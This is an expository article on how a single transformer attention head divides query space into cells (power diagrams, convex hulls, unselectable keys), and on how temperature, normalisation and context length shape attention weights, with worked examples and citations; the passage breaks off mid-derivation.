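# Geometric regions of attention: what they explain about transformers and where they stop explaining

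## Attention heads, regions and the test of a useful explanation

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in current large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in a high-dimensional space. For each token, the head assigns weights to the tokens in the context and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, which lets information pass from one token to another.

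Because the inputs are points, we can divide their space into regions, for instance by grouping all the points for which the head gives its largest weight to the same token. A reader who knows which region an input lies in might then know what the head will do with it, without following the arithmetic. We need both mathematics and measurement to determine how far this holds for one head and for a whole trained model.

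### How one head computes its output

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula below. Let the context contain $N$ tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A head has three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which it learns in training. It multiplies the vector $x$ of the current token by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q = xW_Q$. It multiplies every token in the context by the other two matrices to get a key, $k_j = x_jW_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_jW_V$. The score of token $j$ is the dot product of the query and that token's key, $s_j = q \cdot k_j$: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights $p_j$ that sum to one, and the head outputs the average $z$ of the values under those weights:

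$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{s_l/\tau}}, \qquad z = \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j v_j .$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and lowering it gives more weight to the winning token, the one whose key has the highest score. In the original design $\tau = \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query, so a head with $d_k = 64$ divides every score by 8. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, during training, such large scores would push softmax into a range where it barely responds to small changes.

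A toy head with $d_k = 2$ has the query $(2, 1)$ and three tokens with keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The scores are 2, 1 and −2. At temperature $\tau = \sqrt{2}$, the weights are about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. If the tokens have scalar values 10, 0 and −10, the output is about 6.1. At $\tau = 0.25$, the first weight rises to 0.98 and the output to 9.8. As the temperature goes to zero, the head approaches hard attention, where all the weight is on the highest-scoring token and the output is that token's value, 10.

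For fixed keys, a cell is the set of queries for which the same token has the highest attention score. A head's cells have flat sides and form a power diagram.

### The network around the head

A transformer stacks many layers, most of which contain several attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as keeping a running vector at each token position, which it calls the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth it equals the token's embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) plus the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

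In the original model, the stream had 512 entries, and each attention layer ran eight heads with queries of 64 entries. Vaswani and colleagues joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the eight results. Heads in a layer therefore work independently, and each contributes one term to a sum, so knowing which token wins in one head does not determine the other seven terms.

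A feed-forward layer follows the attention layer and processes each position separately. In the original 2017 model, it maps the 512 entries to 2,048, replaces every negative number with zero, and maps the result back to 512. Transformers also use normalisation, which rescales a vector according to the spread of its own entries. The 2017 model normalises after each addition to the stream, while Elhage and colleagues describe models that normalise at the start of each layer. GPT-type language models use a mask that lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

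### Polytopes, linear regions and why softmax has none

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear inequality such as $w \cdot x \le c$ selects the points on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of such inequalities, so it is convex and has flat sides. Some mathematicians use the word only for sets of finite extent, but the polytopes in this subject often extend to infinity.

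An affine map $x \mapsto Ax + b$ multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $A$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. A linear region of a network is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map.

The simplest source of such regions is a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, which computes $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. For example, a neuron with two inputs might compute $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. It outputs zero on one side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ on the other, and both are affine functions of the input. The boundary is straight because the neuron switches between them where an affine function of the input equals zero.

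Adding neurons to a layer adds lines that divide the plane. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a layer of three ReLU neurons. Three neurons have $2^3 = 8$ patterns of on and off, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, and in this example no input switches all three neurons off. A second layer cuts each of these pieces again. Its boundaries are straight within a piece and can bend where they pass into the next.

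Papers differ in how they define a linear region. Huchette and colleagues define it by which neurons are on, so a network may compute the same affine map on two neighbouring regions. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, define it by the map itself, as above. The choice of definition affects both the number of regions and their shapes. A fixed on-off pattern always gives a convex polytope, but a region defined by its map may join several of these polytopes. For example, a small ReLU network can compute $\max(0, \min(x_1, x_2))$, which is zero on a non-convex, L-shaped region covering three quarters of the plane.

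Softmax at a positive temperature contains no switch of this kind. With two tokens, the first weight is $1/(1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)/\tau})$, an S-shaped curve with no straight segment. With any number of tokens, the output is a ratio of sums of exponentials, and such a function must be affine everywhere if it is affine on any small patch. The output is also a weighted average of the values, so it is bounded, and a bounded affine map is constant. A head can therefore have an affine piece only if its output never varies with the query, for example because all the values are equal.

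Su and Liu accept that softmax attention is generally non-affine on every open set, and their counts of linear regions apply to a zero-temperature model with the normalisation removed. The cells stay the same at every temperature, because softmax preserves the order of the scores and so the highest score always gets the largest weight. In a real head, however, the output is not constant inside a cell. Cells and linear regions are therefore different, and a result about one needs a further argument before it applies to the other.

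### Three spaces that are easy to confuse

A region also belongs to a particular space, and with transformers there are at least three candidates.

One is the query space of a single head, with the keys held fixed. It has 64 dimensions in the original model. Each point is a query, and the cells are regions of this space.

Regions can also be drawn in the residual stream at one position, which has 512 dimensions. If we ignore normalisation and keep the keys fixed, a cell $C_j$ in query space corresponds to the set of stream vectors $x$ for which $xW_Q$ lies in $C_j$. That set still has flat sides. But $W_Q$ maps 512 dimensions to 64, so $x$ can move in at least 448 independent directions without changing the query. The head's cells contain no information about those directions, although other heads and the feed-forward layer may respond to them strongly. So one head's regions in the stream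 are a poor guide to the regions of the layer, let alone those of the model.

In the space of whole input sequences, which has $512N$ dimensions, the keys vary as well as the query, and Su and Liu note that the inequalities that decide the winner become quadratic in general. A case with one number per token shows this. Suppose the queries and keys equal the tokens themselves. Token 1 then gives token 2 a higher score than token 3 when $x_1(x_2 - x_3) > 0$. With $x_2 = 5$ and $x_3 = 3$ fixed, this holds for all positive $x_1$, which form a single half-line. If all three can vary, it holds when $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 > x_3$, and also when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2 < x_3$, so the region consists of two separate wedges. When tokens have two or more entries, its boundary is curved.

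Most exact results assume that one token's vector varies while the keys and values of its context stay fixed. This is restrictive even for a single token, because in a language model a token also attends to itself. Changing its vector changes one of the keys, so the analysis has to hold that key fixed or leave it out.

### Four tests for a region description

Researchers have already used regions to explain networks small enough to describe exactly. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that lists the polytopes containing the training data and gives the linear classifier the network applies in each. One of their networks told coats from pullovers in small grey images. Its ten hidden neurons allow up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and OpenBox found 23. On a sample of 600 test images, the method reproduced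 the network's predictions exactly, as the mathematics guarantees. But each classifier had one coefficient per pixel, and Chu and colleagues concede that these were cluttered and possibly hard to understand. An exact description with few regions can therefore still leave a person unable to say which features the network relies on. The coefficients became clearer only when they trained a different network, with non-negative and sparse weights, which had almost the same test accuracy (0.867 against 0.868).

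A useful explanation therefore needs to be more than exact. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects from the philosophy of science the properties that make one explanation of a neural network better than another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, requires an explanation to be faithful to the computation, legible, and broad enough to transfer across examples. For regions, these ideas reduce to four questions.

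1. Does the region predict the output? Give someone only the region in which an input lies, let them guess the output, and measure the error. This tests what *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls behavioural faithfulness, the agreement of outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter and requires the explanation to match the computation step by step. The choice of measure matters as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that existing criteria rank explanations differently, and breaks each criterion into the comparisons it draws, the way it assesses them and the way it aggregates the results. A bare claim that regions are "faithful" settles little until someone specifies all three.

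2. Can it be described briefly? A table that gives every known input a region of its own predicts perfectly and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They may rank explanations differently, and for regions the gap can be wide, since a short list of keys may generate a very large number of inequalities. One way to weigh brevity against accuracy is their formula for an explanation that is hard to vary: no small edit should increase the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.

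3. Does moving an input across the boundary change behaviour? The fair comparison is a move of the same length that stays inside the region. If both change the output equally, the boundary marks nothing of importance to the model, even if it is mathematically exact. Natural data cannot decide this alone. As *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes, agreement on naturally occurring inputs shows only that an explanation fits what people observe, and it takes interventions to show that the explanation is causally faithful.

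4. Does the description hold on new inputs? Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness, and compare it to performance on a held-out test set. For attention the test is demanding, because a new text usually brings new keys and the cells change with them. A description of one context's cells passes only if it comes with a rule for finding the cells of the next.

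## How one head divides its queries into cells

For a single head, there is an exact rule for finding the cells from the keys of any context.

### From dot products to a power diagram

With the keys held fixed, token $j$ wins at a query $q$ when $q \cdot k_j \ge q \cdot k_l$ for every other token $l$. The same dot product appears when we expand a squared distance:

$$\|q-k_j\|^2-\|k_j\|^2=\|q\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_j .$$

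The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every token, so the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest left-hand side. That side is a squared distance to a site minus the site's weight, which is the quantity that defines a power diagram. The sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths:

$$C_j=\{\,q:\ \|q-k_j\|^2-\|k_j\|^2\le\|q-k_l\|^2-\|k_l\|^2\ \text{ for all } l\ne j\,\}.$$

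Su and Liu prove this for hard attention with fixed keys, and they allow some cells to be empty.

An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to its nearest site, so the boundary between two sites lies halfway between them. In a head, tokens $j$ and $l$ tie where $q\cdot(k_j-k_l)=0$. The weights have shifted the halfway boundary to this parallel hyperplane through the origin. For the keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for example, the halfway line is $2q_1-q_2=1.5$ and the head's boundary is $2q_1-q_2=0$.

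All boundaries pass through the origin, so each cell is a cone, meaning that if it contains a query, it also contains every positive multiple of that query. Tripling a query triples all its scores and keeps their order, so lengthening a query never changes which key scores highest. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) shows that the query's length acts as an inverse temperature, so lengthening the query does shift weight towards that key.

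If all keys have the same length, their weights cancel and the power diagram becomes an ordinary Voronoi diagram. The highest-scoring key is then both the nearest to the query and the one at the smallest angle to it. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2025) draws cells for tokens in the plane, and these are Voronoi cells when the tokens lie on a common circle.

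When keys have unequal lengths, a query near a key may not select it. Consider the keys $(-1,0)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. The first has the highest score when $q_1\ge|q_2|$, which is a wedge around the positive horizontal axis, on the opposite side of the origin from the key. A query equal to the first key gives it a score of 1 and gives the other two a score of 2. Alcalde and colleagues study a simplified head in which the tokens serve as their own queries and keys. They show that a corner of the token cloud lies in its own cell only if, seen from that corner, the origin and each neighbouring corner are less than 90° apart. For random tokens, this becomes almost certain as the number of entries per token grows. Alcalde and colleagues assume a positive definite key-query matrix, however, and note that the low-rank matrices of multi-head attention cannot be positive definite.

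Many models add learned bias vectors to their queries and keys. A key bias $b_K$ adds the same number, $q\cdot b_K$, to every score. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) points out that this makes the key bias redundant, because a shift common to all scores cancels in softmax. A query bias $b_Q$ doesn't change the cells in query space, but it does change them in the residual stream. There the score is $xW_Q\cdot k_j+b_Q\cdot k_j$, and the second term stays the same as $x$ grows. Lengthening a stream vector can therefore change which key scores highest, even though lengthening a query cannot. Some positional encodings add a separate number to each token's score, which moves the cell boundaries off the origin.

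### Four keys in the plane

Suppose four tokens A, B, C and D have keys $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0.5,0.2)$. A and B tie on the line $2q_1=q_2$. At $q=(1,2)$, both score 2 and C scores −3. At $q=(-1,-2)$, both score −2 and C scores highest, at 3, so only the half of the line in the direction $(1,2)$ is a boundary between A and B. By the same calculation, the boundary between A and C is the ray in the direction $(1,-3)$, and the boundary between B and C is the ray in the direction $(-2,1)$.

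These three rays divide the plane into three wedges, and D has none. Its key is a weighted average of the other three:

$$(0.5,\,0.2)=0.36\,(2,0)+0.42\,(0,1)+0.22\,(-1,-1).$$

Since dot products are linear, D's score is the same weighted average of the scores of A, B and C for every query. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so D never has the highest score alone. It ties for the highest score only at the zero query, where every score is zero.

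| Query | A | B | C | D | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | A, B, D, C |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | A, D, C, B |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | 2 | −1 | −0.1 | B, D, C, A |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 2 | −0.7 | C, D, B, A |

The wedges of A, B and C span 135°, 90° and 135°. Each is 180° minus the angle of triangle ABC at that key, so a sharper corner has a wider cell. In any number of dimensions, the cells are determined by the convex hull of the keys, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A token's cell consists of the directions in which its key is the farthest point of the hull. These cells are cones, and geometers call the collection the normal fan of the hull. Su and Liu use it to count cells. A head with $N$ keys has at most $N$ cells.

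The hull is also useful for computation. For keys in the plane, *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) gives an algorithm that builds the hull in time nearly proportional to the number of keys, then looks up each query's top score almost immediately. The algorithm first recentres the keys on a point inside the hull and writes each key as a fraction of the boundary point in the same direction. This fraction also limits how close a token's score can come to the top score. In our example, the origin already lies inside the triangle, so the keys don't need recentring. D's key is 0.45 of the way from the origin to the edge between A and B, so D's score is never more than 0.45 times the top score, whatever the query.

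### Keys that no query selects

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, call keys such as D's "unselectable" and prove that every key in the interior of the hull is unselectable. Each corner of the hull has the highest score, with no ties, for a full-dimensional set of queries, provided that no other token has the same key. A key on an edge or face of the hull that is not a corner can tie for the highest score but never have it alone.

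An unselectable token still influences the output. At the query $(1,-1)$ and temperature $\sqrt2$, for example, D receives about 18% of the weight. An unselectable token can never receive more than half the weight, because some other token always scores at least as high. A list of cells omits such tokens, so it doesn't show their contribution.

To find out how often this happens in a trained model, Brody and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps. It had the GPT-2 architecture with four layers, but its residual stream had only 8 entries and its context window had 1,024 tokens. They compared two versions. One used standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The other left out the division, which they call scaling. On 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset, they measured the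 share of unselectable vectors entering each attention layer:

| Version | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 51.0% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| With scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Brody and colleagues ran a model without normalisation on film reviews, the unselectable tokens included words that matter for judging a review, such as "fun", "success" and "entertainment". The version without scaling also had higher training and test loss. They link the higher loss to the unselectable keys, but removing the scaling also changes other aspects of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

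The zeros arise because layer normalisation, without its learned gain and bias, puts every vector of $d$ entries on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. No point on a sphere lies inside the convex hull of other points on it, so every distinct vector is a corner of the hull. A query that points the same way as a given vector selects it.

Brody and colleagues say these effects appear mainly in small models and are less evident in larger ones. They expect that a vector with more entries is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others. Counting dimensions partly supports this. In the 64-dimensional query space of the original transformer, a key can lie in the interior of the hull of other keys only if there are at least 65 of them. Any 65 keys in general position are therefore all corners of their hull, but in a context of several thousand tokens, some keys may not be.

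Alcalde and colleagues suggest that corners are rare in practice, often numbering in the tens even for thousands of tokens. The studies they cite in support mostly measure how many tokens receive substantial attention, which is different from the number of corners. A token can be a corner of the hull and still receive little attention because hardly any queries fall in its cell.

### Why normalising the stream is not enough

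The guarantee of Brody and colleagues applies to the vectors that enter the attention layer. They write the score as a dot product in which the key is the normalised stream vector and the query is everything else, $xW_QW_K^\top/\sqrt d$. Their argument requires that this query can point in any direction, but in a head with $d_k$ smaller than the width of the stream, the query always lies in a subspace of at most $d_k$ dimensions.

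The guarantee can fail even in a small case. Suppose the stream has three entries and layer normalisation produces the vectors $(1.41,-0.71,-0.71)$, $(1.22,-1.22,0)$ and $(-0.71,1.41,-0.71)$. All three have length $\sqrt3$, so each is a corner in the stream. A head with $d_k=1$ whose matrix $W_K$ picks out the first entry has keys 1.41, 1.22 and −0.71, and its query is a single number. A positive query selects the first token and a negative query selects the third, so no query selects the second.

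Projection can only add unselectable tokens. If a stream vector is a weighted average of other stream vectors, its key is the same weighted average of their keys, so it is unselectable in every head. The percentages that Brody and colleagues report are therefore lower bounds for each head. Even where they report zero, as for normalised models, a head may well have unselectable tokens that their measurement could not detect.

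The guarantee holds again if the model normalises the queries and keys of each head separately, which is called query-key normalisation. The keys then lie on a sphere in the head's own space, so every distinct key is a corner and the cells form an ordinary Voronoi diagram. However, *DensityKV* (2026), a method for compressing the memory of video-generating models, notes that normalising a wide vector before splitting it into heads does not fix the length of each head's key. For example, $(1.73,0,1,0)$, $(1,0,1.73,0)$ and $(-1,0,1.73,0)$ all have length 2. If the first head takes the first two entries, its keys are $(1.73,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and $(1,0)$ never scores higher than both of the others. *DensityKV* found that the video models it tested do not give every head's keys unit length, so it treats key length as part of how these models attend.

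Even normalisation within each head only shows that, for each key, some vector in query space would select it, and the head may never produce that vector. If $W_Q$ maps all inputs into a smaller subspace, we have to project the keys onto that subspace and check again whether each one is a vertex of their convex hull.

### Do longer keys have larger cells?

A key's weight in the power diagram is its squared length, but longer keys do not always have larger cells. Lengthening a key is certain not to shrink its cell if the hull of the keys contains the origin. Zero is then a weighted average of the scores, so the top score is never negative, and lengthening the key with the top score cannot lower that score. In the four-key example, moving A's key from $(2,0)$ to $(4,0)$ widens its wedge from 135° to about 155°.

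If the origin lies outside the hull, lengthening a key can narrow its wedge instead. In the earlier example with keys $(-1,0)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, the first key's wedge spans 90°. Lengthening that key to $(-1.5,0)$ narrows the wedge to 53°, and at $(-2,0)$ the wedge disappears because the key lies on the edge between the other two.

Comparing the lengths of different keys is even less reliable, because these lengths depend on arbitrary choices, such as where to put the origin. Subtracting one vector from every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. *WildCat* (2026), a method for approximating attention, relies on this fact. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls it the redundancy of key biases and treats it as well known. If we subtract $(2,0)$ from all four keys in the example, A's key becomes $(0,0)$, which has length zero, but A keeps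 its 135° wedge. D's key becomes $(-1.5,0.2)$, which is longer than A's, but D still never wins.

The coordinates of query space are also arbitrary. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QP$ and $W_K$ by $W_KP^{-\top}$ leaves every score the same for any invertible matrix $P$. If $P$ multiplies the first entry of each query by 4, the first entry of each key is divided by 4. A's key, the longest of the four at $(2,0)$, becomes $(0.5,0)$, which is shorter than B's and C's. Its wedge narrows from 135° to 63°, but every input still selects the same token. The length of a key and the angle of its cell therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, even when the head computes the same thing. The share of actual queries that fall in the cell is a property of what the head computes, and it depends on where the queries lie.

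In measurements of trained models, longer keys mostly do not attract more attention. These measurements come from work on the KV cache, the memory in which a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. In *A Simple and Effective $L_2$ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that shorter keys tend to receive more attention in most layers of Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta. The relation was weak in the first two layers and in some layers around the twelfth.

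They tested this by deleting the longest half of the keys in a version of the model adapted to long texts. The model still found a sentence hidden in a long document with 99% accuracy. When they kept only the longest keys, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Deleting keys at random lowered accuracy more than deleting the longest ones.

These results concern attention weight, which is not the same as the number of queries a token wins. Some of the effect also comes from a few unusual tokens. The start-of-text marker and the full stop have very short keys and receive attention from many different queries. Devoto and colleagues found that a few large entries dominate such keys. Zeroing these entries changed the attention pattern significantly, while zeroing random entries did not have the same effect.

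Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, explain this with the average query. A key's average score over many queries equals its dot product with their mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean query of each head they tested lies almost entirely along a single direction $u$, so the average score is roughly $\kappa\,(k_j\cdot u)$ for some positive constant $\kappa$. In the vast majority of heads in trained language models, the keys point away from $u$, so their average scores are negative, and a longer key at the same angle scores lower on average.

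The three-key example has the same arrangement. Its keys all point left, and queries near $(1,0)$ select the shortest key even though it has the narrowest wedge. If a head's keys all lie on the side opposite $u$, their hull cannot contain the origin, so the head does not meet the condition under which a longer key has a larger cell.

This explanation also predicts that $k_j\cdot u$ tracks attention better than length does, because it takes the angle into account. Godey and colleagues confirmed this for most heads of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They also found that $u$ hardly changes when they estimate it from different collections of text. The direction therefore still describes the head in new contexts, even though the cells change. It predicts which tokens receive attention on average, but not which token receives the most from a particular query.

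Newer cache methods score a key by its position relative to the other keys. *ManifoldKV* (2026) describes one, KeyDiff, which discards keys that point in nearly the same direction as the mean key. *ManifoldKV*'s own method looks for outliers by Euclidean distance from the mean. This distance has the advantage of staying the same when all keys shift together, and the key farthest from the mean is always a corner of the hull. But a change of coordinates can alter this distance too, so it remains a rule of thumb.

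### Winners and full rankings

All queries in a cell give the same token the highest score, but they can rank the other tokens differently. The queries $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both select A with a score of 2. Under one query, B comes second and D third, while under the other, D comes second and B last.

To record the full order, we need a boundary wherever any two tokens tie, including ties below first place. Four tokens form six pairs, and in the example their tie lines divide the plane into 12 wedges, four in each of the three cells. Su and Liu call the additional pieces ghost regions, because crossing from one to another within a cell does not change the winner. With $M$ distinct keys, one cell can contain up to $(M-1)!$ orderings. How many occur depends on the geometry of the keys, and Su and Liu make no claim about how common they are.

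In many dimensions, there can be far more orderings of the keys than cells. With 65 keys in general position in a 64-dimensional query space, there are 65 cells, one for each key, but all $65! \approx 8\times10^{90}$ orderings occur. The full ranking contains more information about the output than the winner alone, because lower-ranked tokens also receive weight at any positive temperature. But no one could list that many regions, and even a full ranking does not give the gaps between scores, on which the weights depend.

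Recording only the winner and the runner-up is a compromise that gives at most $N(N-1)$ regions for $N$ tokens, and nine in the four-key example. D is the runner-up in three of them, although it is missing from the list of cells.

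## What temperature does to a cell

Attention weights depend on the gaps between scores, and queries in the same cell can have very different gaps. The earlier example used four keys, A $(2,0)$, B $(0,1)$, C $(-1,-1)$ and D $(0.5,0.2)$. Here the temperature is $\tau=1$, and the keys' tokens have the scalar values 10, 0, −10 and 0, respectively. The queries $(0.1,0.1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ all lie in A's cell, and they rank the four tokens in the same order because they point in the same direction.

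| Query | Margin | Weight on A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 19% | 25% | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 60% | 22% | 1% | 16% | 5.9 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 93% | 5% | under 0.1% | 2% | 9.3 |

Someone who knows only that A wins would guess an output of 10. That guess is off by 9.0 for the shortest query, 4.1 for the middle one and 0.7 for the longest.

Temperature determines how far inside a cell a query must be for the output to be close to the winner's value, but it does not move the boundaries. Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 1/3 has the same effect here as tripling the query, raising A's weight at $(1,1)$ from 60% to 93%.

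### How far inside the cell is far enough

Su and Liu answer this by trimming each cell. For a margin $\delta>0$, they keep only the queries at which token $i$ beats every other token by at least $\delta$. At such a query, each losing token has at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$ times the winner's weight. There are $N-1$ losing tokens, so together they hold at most

$$1-p_i\le (N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

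The same factor limits how far the output $z$ can be from the winner's value $v_i$ and how fast it can change with the query:

$$\|z(q)-v_i\|\le D_i\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau},\qquad \|J(q)\|\le \frac{2D_iK_i}{\tau}\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the output changes with each entry of the query. $D_i$ is the largest distance from the winner's value to any other value, and $K_i$ is the largest distance from the winner's key to any other key. So deep inside a cell, the head is close to a constant function of the query.

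In the four-key example, the first bound limits the losing tokens' total weight to 15% at $(3,3)$, where the actual figure is 6.5%. At $(1,1)$ the bound is 110%, which is useless because the weight can't exceed 100%. The proof also contains a slightly tighter bound, $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ with $\alpha=(N-1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$, which gives 52% at $(1,1)$, where the actual figure is 40%.

The guarantee requires a larger margin in longer contexts. With 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing that the losing tokens' combined weight stays below 1% requires $\delta/\tau$ of about 11.5. A head with 64-dimensional keys has $\tau=8$, so the raw margin $\delta$ has to be about 92.

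This condition is sufficient, but a head can put 99% of its weight on the winner with a much smaller margin. The bound covers the worst case, in which all 999 losing tokens tie for second place. If only one of them is close and the others are far behind, $\delta/\tau=\log 99\approx4.6$ is enough, a raw margin of about 37. Below 4.6, the runner-up alone gets more than 1/99 of the winner's weight, so the winner cannot reach 99%. Between 4.6 and 11.5, the answer depends on how many other tokens have scores near the top, which cannot be determined from the cell or the margin.

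Lowering the temperature squeezes the variation near a boundary into a narrower band but does not remove it. With two tokens, the first one's weight falls from 99% to 1% as its score lead over the second changes from $4.6\tau$ to $-4.6\tau$. For keys A and B alone at $\tau=1$, this transition fills a band about 4.1 units wide in query space. Halving $\tau$ halves the width and doubles the slope in the middle. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) note in *Tropical Attention* that the softmax Jacobian grows like $1/\tau$ as $\tau$ approaches zero, which can destabilise gradients during training. They also argue that softmax attention is a poor match for problems with flat-sided solution regions, because its decision boundaries are curved. With fixed keys, however, the boundaries between winners stay flat, and softmax only blurs the output across them.

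### How the spread of scores limits the winner

We can also ask how much weight the winner can possibly get. Suppose a query's scores, after division by $\tau$, span at most $\Delta$ from highest to lowest. Every losing token then has at least $e^{-\Delta}$ times the winner's weight. Since the weights sum to one,

$$p_{\text{win}}\le\frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-\Delta}}=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}.$$

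With a spread of $\Delta=5$ and $N=1{,}000$ tokens, the top-scoring token gets at most 13% of the attention. With 10,000 tokens, it gets at most 1.5%. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a study of how attention sharpens during pretraining, expresses the same limit as a minimum spread. To give one token a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the scores must span at least $\log\big((N-1)(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. For a weight of 99% among 1,000 tokens, the minimum is again 11.5. A margin of that size also guarantees 99%.

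*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit applies to whole transformers. If the vocabulary is finite and every layer is continuous, the vectors inside the model stay within a bounded set, whatever the length of the input. The attention scores therefore differ by at most a fixed amount $\Delta$, and each weight over $N$ tokens is at most $e^{\Delta}/N$. As the context grows, every weight in every head that attends to the whole context must approach zero, an effect the paper calls dispersion.

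How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of program code through two of Google's Gemma models. The spread averaged 5.69 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 across those of the 7-billion-parameter model. If these are the scores that enter softmax, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give its highest-scoring token at most 7% of the weight at that length. But spreads in the smaller model ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, and a spread of 14.78 still allows 99.8%. If the spread stayed the same as the input grew, the theorem's formula would force all weights below 1% after about 30,000 tokens at the average spread, but only after roughly 260 million at the largest. Dispersion is therefore a practical limit for typical heads but not for the sharpest ones.

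To see the effect on a task, Veličković and colleagues trained a single-head model to report a feature of the largest item in a set. The training sets had at most 16 items, and the items in the larger test sets came from the same distribution.

| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy, adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

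The second row shows their partial remedy, which lowers the temperature when the weights are spread out. The gains are small, partly because the correct item does not always have the highest score in a large set, and a lower temperature then moves weight towards the wrong item. They warn against switching a trained model to hard attention for the same reason. Replacing each head's output with the value of its highest-scoring item may therefore give a worse model as well as an inaccurate description of the original.

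A model could avoid the limit by learning larger scores, but this has drawbacks. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread is at most proportional to the largest singular values of the query and key matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector), so a wide spread needs large weights when the input vectors have limited length. *MERIT* (2025), which presents a method for training with large batches, describes how attention collapses onto single tokens and training becomes unstable when scores grow too quickly.

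### Temperatures that depend on context length

Another way to counter dispersion is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the number of tokens $N$. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies them by $s\log N$, where each head learns its own $s$. Models trained this way lowered their loss faster and retrieved information from long contexts better. Alibaba's Qwen models use a logarithmic factor on inputs longer than their training length. YaRN, a method for extending existing models' context, uses a factor of order $(\log N)^2$.

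Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, explain the logarithm with a simplified model. Every token serves as its own query, key and value. All tokens have length one after normalisation, and any two of them have the dot product $\rho$. Each token therefore gives itself a score of 1 and every other token a score of $\rho$. If we multiply these scores by $\gamma\log N$, the winner's weight is

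$$p_{\text{win}}=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,N^{-\gamma(1-\rho)}}.$$

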